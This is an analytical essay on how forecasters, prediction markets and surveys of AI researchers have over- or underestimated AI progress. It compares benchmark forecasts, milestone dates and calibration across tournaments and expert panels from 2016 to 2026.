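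The forecasters had information that could have improved their forecast. MMLU scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, but Hypermind's median allowed for a rise of only 5. The median was also below what the best existing systems could have scored together. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, out of 57 in total, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Using Minerva for those subjects would have raised the score by 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, to 74.2%. Steinhardt put the chance that someone would build a single system combining the two within the year at about 65%. But there were other ways to raise the score, and he wrote at the time that Hypermind's median seemed too low.

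Steinhardt's own forecasts came from an hour-long exercise with his research group. MATH scores had risen by 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, a pace that would have taken them to about 85% by June 2023. The group expected progress to slow after the first big jump, based on the history of other benchmarks. At 60% of the earlier pace, the score would reach 71%. They also listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts and more training data, and estimated how much each might add. A year later, Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that most of the improvements he had listed took place, although he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that larger models would usually have more training data.

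Steinhardt slightly overestimated the MATH result, which landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and underestimated the MMLU result, which landed at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. These are not two independent successes, because he had seen the Metaculus median for MATH and moved his forecast towards it.

Some of Hypermind's error on MMLU may have had little to do with reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record in June 2023, and a participant who commented on Steinhardt's post had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Hypermind's other forecasters didn't have access to that score, but presumably most Metaculus users didn't either, and they came within about 3 points of the result. Someone also suggested in the comments that some people on Hypermind never updated their 2021 forecasts.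 If so, the platform's median partly reflects inattention and is weaker evidence about whether people learn from their errors.

Steinhardt's second evaluation covers only MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks where forecasters most underestimated progress in the first round, so it can't show whether they had also adjusted their forecasts for video recognition or robustness.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

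The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups spent four months explaining their forecasts to each other. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

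By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
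| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over many questions, the probabilities a well-calibrated group gives to scores at least as high as the real ones should average about 50%. The superforecasters and the experts were both below 50% on all four questions, the superforecasters by much more. But a single surprise, such as an unexpectedly good new generation of models, could have raised all four scores. In that case, even a perfectly calibrated group would see results as far above its forecasts as the superforecasters did about one time in ten, and as far above as the experts did about one time in four.

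The Olympiad question asked for a date, so it could have resolved by 2025 only if AI won early. But the result was not a fluke. In 2025 every AI system failed the contest's last problem, which is usually its hardest. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

Part of the superforecasters' error on MATH seems to have come from missing recent news. In their first answers, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at 55%, only about 5 points above what Minerva had already achieved. Many submitted these answers in July 2022, within weeks of Google's Minerva paper, and Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time to take it into account. By June 2023, a year before the date they were forecasting, the record was already above 69%.

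By the final stage, at least some participants knew that earlier forecasts had been too low. One cited the MATH result from Steinhardt's first round as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The group's final forecasts were still too low, so this awareness was not enough to correct them.

In 2023, before the outcomes were known, Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and the table supports that ranking. It also casts some doubt on his earlier guess that machine-learning researchers would do worst. He based that guess on informal conversations, while the tournament's experts gave considered numbers and had some incentive to be accurate. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than their colleagues.

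Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The participants therefore had no general habit of underestimating technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI could reflect superior knowledge, but so far they are also consistent with experts simply being more optimistic about technology in their own field.

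Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The record on MATH, by contrast, rose from 7% to 50% in a day.

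### Metaculus and other measures of AI progress

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus, with lead times from six months to more than six years. As well as benchmark scores, they covered computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used these to look for bias in the forecasts.

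For each question, Prieto calculated where the outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the true value was at the 80th percentile, the crowd had given an 80% chance to a lower value. He reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress, as with some measures of error. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions. If forecasters underestimate progress, too many outcomes land near the top.

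Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But the categories differed:

- On benchmarks, the crowd underestimated progress.
- On computing power and the number of papers, it overestimated progress.
- On economic indicators, it slightly overestimated progress, though by no more than chance could explain.

The pooled result hides a real difference between categories because their errors partly cancelled out. Prieto suggests that AI may have improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind. He has doubts about this explanation because some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. One measured the power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Some of the top machines did not have the kind of chip used to train AI. The number of papers in a six-month period can also depend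 more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

These overestimates were often large. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. The crowd's accuracy was also poor overall. Its score averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Accuracy did not worsen as lead times grew from under a year to about two years, so the errors don't seem to come mainly from looking too far ahead.

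Two earlier sets of questions show no general underestimation either. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered 34 questions that have since resolved. Prieto found no bias in their forecasts, although there were too few questions to compare categories. He also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Prieto notes that his own analysis overlaps somewhat with earlier ones, so these results are not fully independent.

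Most of the 69 questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after it. They show that crowds did not underestimate every measure of AI progress in the years before 2023, but they provide limited evidence about later forecasts, made once language models had become the centre of the field.

### One million forecasts

The largest study of crowd forecasts, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, analysed about a million forecasts with known outcomes. It appeared first as the preprint *The knowability of the future* and then in *PNAS* in October 2026. The forecasts come from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%. The questions extend far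 beyond AI, covering 12 domains with lead times from hours to years.

Overall, the probabilities were very well calibrated. However, according to a summary from the *PNAS* paper quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, forecasts in some important areas erred systematically in one direction. Blizovsky (2026), in *Tel Aviv University study*, a Hebrew news report on the science site Hayadan, reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections.

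This is the reverse of what happened on MATH and MMLU, but the two findings are compatible. Many technology questions are not about AI, and many AI questions are not about how well a system performs. Suppose a crowd gives events like product launches a 40% chance of happening by a certain date, and only 30% of them do. The crowd was too optimistic about launches, but it can still underestimate how well the released products will score. Benchmark questions must also be a tiny share of a million forecasts, so good overall calibration is almost no evidence of good calibration on benchmarks.

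Well-calibrated forecasts can also be of little use. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) describes a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning. If there are no draws, half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone pick the winner. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By that measure, a market that gave one team in each game a near-certain chance of winning, and was wrong in 1% of games, would do far better, even if its calibration was slightly off.

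### Why tournaments rarely repeat the same question

Organisers can ask about inflation year after year, but a benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once the best scores are stuck close to the maximum. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Organisers then have to write questions about a new benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the next forecast's accuracy reflects learning by the forecasters or just the different test.

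A benchmark's ceiling limits how far forecasters can underestimate the results, even before the benchmark saturates. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU, so the crowd could have underestimated the results by at most 12 and 7 percentage points, but could have overestimated them by much more. Underestimates measured in percentage points will get smaller from round to round, even if the forecasters have learned nothing. Measuring errors in log-odds avoids much of this problem, except very close to the ceiling.

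Questions about general AI don't have a ceiling, but they take many years to settle. The blog post *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that even excellent forecasters are imperfectly suited to long-term questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was by 2100, so the short-term results don't yet favour either side of that argument. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

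## Surveys of AI researchers on milestone dates

Tournaments rarely repeat a question, but the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has repeatedly asked AI researchers about largely the same milestones since 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey. It asks when AI will reach milestones such as folding laundry as well as the best humans, writing a high-school history essay, or doing every human job.

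### Samples and response rates

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 survey respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2024 survey took place in December, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

The first two surveys went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's best-known conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016. The median can therefore shift between surveys because researchers changed their minds, or just because different researchers answered.

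With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes using payments, repeated reminders and invitations that obscured the topic to reduce this problem. Some researchers still objected to the content, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was among the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he writes that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That bias would make the forecast dates too early, so it can't explain why the surveys sometimes underestimated progress.

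### Wordings that give different dates

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two question wordings. With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. With the fixed-years wording, they give the chance that the milestone will have happened by particular years, such as 2026 and 2036. If people had settled views, both wordings would lead to the same date.

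The wording of a survey question can affect whether a forecast turns out too early or too late. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when AI would be able to sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes. Asterisk reports that respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% answered about 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 answered 50%. Asterisk judges that AI reached the milestone in 2021, which makes the first forecast about a year too early and the second about five years too late. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap, apart from sampling noise.

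The gap is much larger for human-level AI. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Another asks when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts instead put even odds many decades apart:

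| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Respondents answer a series of questions about particular occupations before the one about all occupations. Thinking about specific jobs may remind them of obstacles, but the survey can't separate that effect from the effect of the wording.

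Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved slightly earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later, so the apparent trend in expert opinion depended on the question. In the 2023 survey, the first after the release of ChatGPT, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively. The subtitle of the 2024 report, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

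Each date in the table depends on choices made after the survey. Respondents each give three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve through each person's three points, then combine the curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts) first gave the 2022 survey's date for every task as 2059, and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased this headline figure. A shift of a year or two between surveys therefore means very little.

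Nobody can yet calculate the error of most of these dates, because they are decades away. The narrower milestones provide better evidence.

### How the 2016 dates turned out

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower milestones. In 2023 Asterisk compared the median predicted date for each with what had happened, and counted six that came early and six that came late. It apparently treated misses of a year or less as on time.

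The early ones included writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech in various accents as well as a human, and giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer. AI reached these four or five years ahead of the median dates. Six other milestones had median dates of 2023 or before, but Asterisk judged that AI hadn't reached them:

- translating as well as a fluent amateur
- handling telephone banking as well as a human
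- beating the best human players of StarCraft
- beating the best human players of Angry Birds
- beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training
- folding laundry as well as the best humans

Angry Birds was the only milestone that missed the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have won by then.

A separate scoring of the 2016 forecasts also found little bias. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Multiplying their expected time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29.

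These results depend on judging when AI first reached each milestone, which Asterisk calls hard and subjective. In its comparison with the 2016 forecasts, Asterisk marks speech transcription as reached in 2022 and building a 3D model from a video as reached in 2021, but it marks both as unreached in its comparison with the 2022 forecasts. Under the stricter grading, only four of the 2016 milestones would have come early.

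### Why early scoring favours underestimates

The easiest way to summarise dated forecasts is to average the errors for milestones AI has reached, but this leaves out overdue milestones, whose missing errors statisticians call censored. In Asterisk's table for the 2016 survey, the 11 milestones reached have an average error of +2.1 years, which looks like a clear underestimate of progress if the overdue milestones are ignored.

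Suppose a group in 2020 considers ten milestones and gives each a median date of 2030. The medians are correctly placed. AI reaches five of the milestones before 2030, in 2022, 2024, 2026, 2027 and 2029, and the other five afterwards, in 2031, 2033, 2034, 2036 and 2038. The errors run from +8 to −8 years and average zero. Someone who scores only the milestones reached so far will get quite different results on the way:

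| Scored at the end of | Milestones reached | Average error of those reached, years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | +7.0 |
| 2030 | 5 | +4.4 |
| 2040 | 10 | 0 |

Halfway through the period, all the milestones counted so far came early, so the group appears to have underestimated progress by more than four years. This apparent bias disappears as the late milestones arrive. The effect is strongest soon after a survey, when people are most interested in how accurate its forecasts were.

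Scoring probabilities at a fixed date avoids the problem because it also counts the milestones that haven't happened, as outcomes of zero. Suppose the same group had given each of the ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. It would have expected two milestones by the first date and five by the second, which matches the number that arrived. This method would still reveal forecasts that really were too slow. If the group had given each milestone only a 5% chance by the end of 2025, it would have expected half a milestone and seen two, an average error of +15 percentage points.

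The fixed-years wording provides these probabilities, and median dates allow a rough version of the calculation. In the 2016 survey, 11 of the 32 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier. According to the same table that gave an average error of +2.1 years, AI had reached 11 milestones by 2023. Only five milestones are on both lists, so the experts were right about how many milestones AI would reach but often wrong about which ones. Asterisk's stricter grading of transcription and 3D models lowers the number reached to nine, which would make the experts slightly too optimistic.

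### The same milestones in 2022

The forecasts in the 2022 survey look much less accurate. Asterisk found that nine milestones had come earlier than the survey's median dates and none had come later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

The absence of late milestones is not evidence of bias, because Asterisk scored the 2022 survey in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds. The number of milestones that arrived early is better evidence. If a calibrated group gave each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving that soon, about three would be expected to do so.

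Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered, though. The poker program Pluribus beat top players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They made similar mistakes about sorting images and writing simple Python programs, which AI had done in 2021. These errors show that many respondents missed or disregarded public information. They may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past, and looked for a harder interpretation of the question.

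ChatGPT appeared about three months after the 2022 survey ended, and Asterisk's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, including answering factual questions better than an expert and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. This was a large error, but one product caused all five misses, so they are close to being one surprise counted five times. The respondents expected the remaining milestone, the history essay, in 2025. The median forecast in 2016 had been 2023, the year Asterisk gives for when it happened.

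Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's median date moved three years later. Asterisk compares this with Platt's Law, an observation that people always put human-level AI about 30 years away. It places the experts about halfway between that habit and sticking to fixed dates. They may have had a sense of how far away a hard-sounding task should be and updated it too little as AI improved.

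Some of the delay was reasonable. Once 2020 had passed without an AI victory at Angry Birds, forecasters had to give a later date. But respondents also moved back the dates of things AI had already done or was about to do. Many of the dates also appear to be rounded. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Eight milestones moved from 2026 to 2027 in this way, which is weak evidence that respondents had changed their minds.

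A few dates, however, moved much earlier. The date for writing a bestselling novel went from 2046 to 2032. In mathematics, the date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university contest, went from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems worthy of top journals went from 2066 to 2037. The experts seem to have noticed that AI was improving at mathematics faster than they had thought.

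The 2023 survey also added new milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports combined forecasts of at least a 50% chance each, by 2028, of AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and of AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Anyone who scores these forecasts before the end of 2028 will face the same censoring problem.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

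The largest miss is in the 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem" until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for solving each of the seven Millennium problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute as subject experts.

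The error is about +28 years. Todd's description suggests that a Millennium problem was only an example of what would count. If so, AI may have reached the milestone a few months sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May 2026, and that AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, in July. All three results came in the same year, so the looser reading hardly changes the error.

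These proofs also meet an older milestone, since they are at least as hard as the publishable theorems in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median forecast for such theorems was 2066 in the 2016 survey, which was at least 40 years too late. By the 2022 survey it had moved 29 years earlier, to 2037, but was still at least 11 years too late.

This question attracts attention because AI solved it early, but respondents could give a median date of 2054 and still think a solution by 2026 was possible. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, even odds after about 30 years would imply a roughly 4% chance by September 2026. Given 30 unrelated milestones with that same chance, a perfectly calibrated group would expect about one to arrive by then.

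Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the miss was not just due to one lucky proof. He expected faster progress than most forecasters, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in benchmarks, and research that needs new ideas. If many of the surveyed researchers thought the same, that one mistake would have made all their mathematics forecasts too late.

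### When the errors went the other way

Early AI researchers made errors of similar size in the opposite direction. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of the field for Open Philanthropy and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so Simon's forecast was about 30 years too early, an error close in size to that of the 2054 forecast.

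The mathematician I. J. Good tried to predict when an "explosion" would occur in which machines design ever better machines. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his estimate had moved 16 years later.

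Muehlhauser also found that some of the most quoted predictions are misleading. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within 20 years "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and others in the field accused the reporter of inventing quotes. People repeat the boldest predictions, so a collection of famous quotes exaggerates how optimistic researchers were.

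A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). A majority therefore expected such computers by 2022, which was too early by most definitions. The survey apparently didn't record how confident respondents were, so we can't check their calibration.

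By the mid-1970s most researchers had recognised how hard the problem was, and few still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser believes that researchers remembered the failure long afterwards. Anyone in the 1970s who used the errors of the previous two decades to correct forecasts would have moved the dates later. That adjustment would have helped with chess but made the 2054 forecast even worse. Muehlhauser knew of no survey conducted between 1972 and 2005 on when human-level AI would arrive, so it is hard to tell when researchers as a group stopped expecting too much.

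## Year-ahead surveys, expert panels and scenarios since 2025

Forecasts for the end of the coming year can be checked much sooner than guesses about 2054. Since late 2024, several groups have made such forecasts about AI, including respondents to an annual survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, and members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, have also been graded by its writers. Some of the groups forecast the same benchmarks, so their errors can be compared directly.

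### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People with these views usually expect powerful AI soon, so they should be among the least likely to underestimate AI progress.

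The survey covered three benchmarks besides RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
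| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | −1.4 points |

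The average error on the four benchmarks scored in percent is about +6.5 points, or +0.27 in log-odds. Without Cybench, it falls to +2.1 points, or +0.02 in log-odds. So this group did not generally underestimate benchmark results, but it badly misjudged Cybench.

Some of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would invite scrutiny. The forecasting error therefore came partly from misjudging companies' behaviour rather than AI's capabilities.

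Respondents forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified because they expected developers to work hard on a benchmark that they often feature in announcements. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning was sound and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. Across Epoch AI's own test runs, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model, so the forecast was close to the models' combined result, although no single model had scored that high.

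The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The AI Futures Project counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after it. These were mostly different people, so the change mostly doesn't show individuals revising their forecasts. But it suggests that a striking result can move a crowd from expecting too little to expecting slightly too much. The later forecasters also started from OpenAI's measurement of about 25%, whereas o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which determined the outcome.

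Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple within a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also add ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

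The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. If the forecasts were calibrated and the events independent, this would happen about 12% of the time, and it would happen more often if one new model could raise several ratings, so the results are weak evidence of a general bias. Epoch AI does think respondents made a specific error in the weapons forecast by doubting that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

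### Early results for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed the next edition of the survey on January 25, 2026, and its questions settle at the end of December. One is what the year's highest score will be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In March, traders on the same question in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 38% chance to a score below 170, 29% to one between 170 and 175, and 33% to a higher score, which puts their median at about 172. The record was 174 by November 11, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, so the traders have been nearly right so far, though the score could still rise before the year ends.

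Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, was less satisfied with her forecast for 2026. She had predicted the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In January the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks of around five hours. Growth at the average pace since 2019 would have raised that to just under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a median forecast of 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

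In February METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra's median had allowed for a little over two doublings in the whole year, and more than one had already happened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Nothing had yet proved the forecast wrong, however. METR has few tasks long enough to test such a model, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubts that METR will be able to measure the horizon at the end of 2026. If it can't, the size of her error may never be known reliably.

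### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month through 2028. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. These experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to represent the US population. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute surveys largely the same people each time.

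Experts' forecasts differ surprisingly little by profession. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of the first three surveys, compares the professions in pairs on every question with a clear direction of progress. Only 7.8% of the comparisons show a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. When the experts' median is wrong, economists and computer scientists have probably made much the same mistake, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

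Within about a year, AI had overtaken or nearly reached several of the experts' medians:

| Question | Asked | Experts' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Apr.–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |

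The FrontierMath comparison needs some care because the test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If nobody could have received credit for any of the faulty problems, a system that now scores 94% would have scored about 55% on the old version, below the experts' median for 2030. This assumption is extreme, since many errors presumably didn't make a problem unsolvable. Even 55% would be far above what most of the panel expected for the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted 32% for that date and was more optimistic than most.

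The record had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents had predicted that result almost exactly. Months after they made their predictions, most LEAP members forecast a lower score for the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 just after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score by the end of that year at 53%.

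But as one reader commented under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the question, the four leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% was about two problems. A system with a one-in-three chance on each problem would solve between two and eight of them about 95% of the time, so its score could range from 13% to 53% by luck alone. The question also counted only the best score of any system, which favours whichever one was luckiest. The forecasts were clearly too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

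The time-horizon forecasts come from the survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and close to the other two.

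The experts' forecast implied about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, close to the average pace since 2019, but the horizon doubled within three weeks. The horizon moves in steps when a strong model appears, so those three weeks don't establish a new pace. The year's final figure will be a better test. Todd had predicted 6 hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track. If he is right, the experts' median will be too low by a factor of almost two.

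Another apparent underestimate may be largely due to the baseline that forecasters were shown. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had given its members a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Someone who expected the share to double would have predicted 4% from the first baseline and about 8%, an overestimate, from the second.

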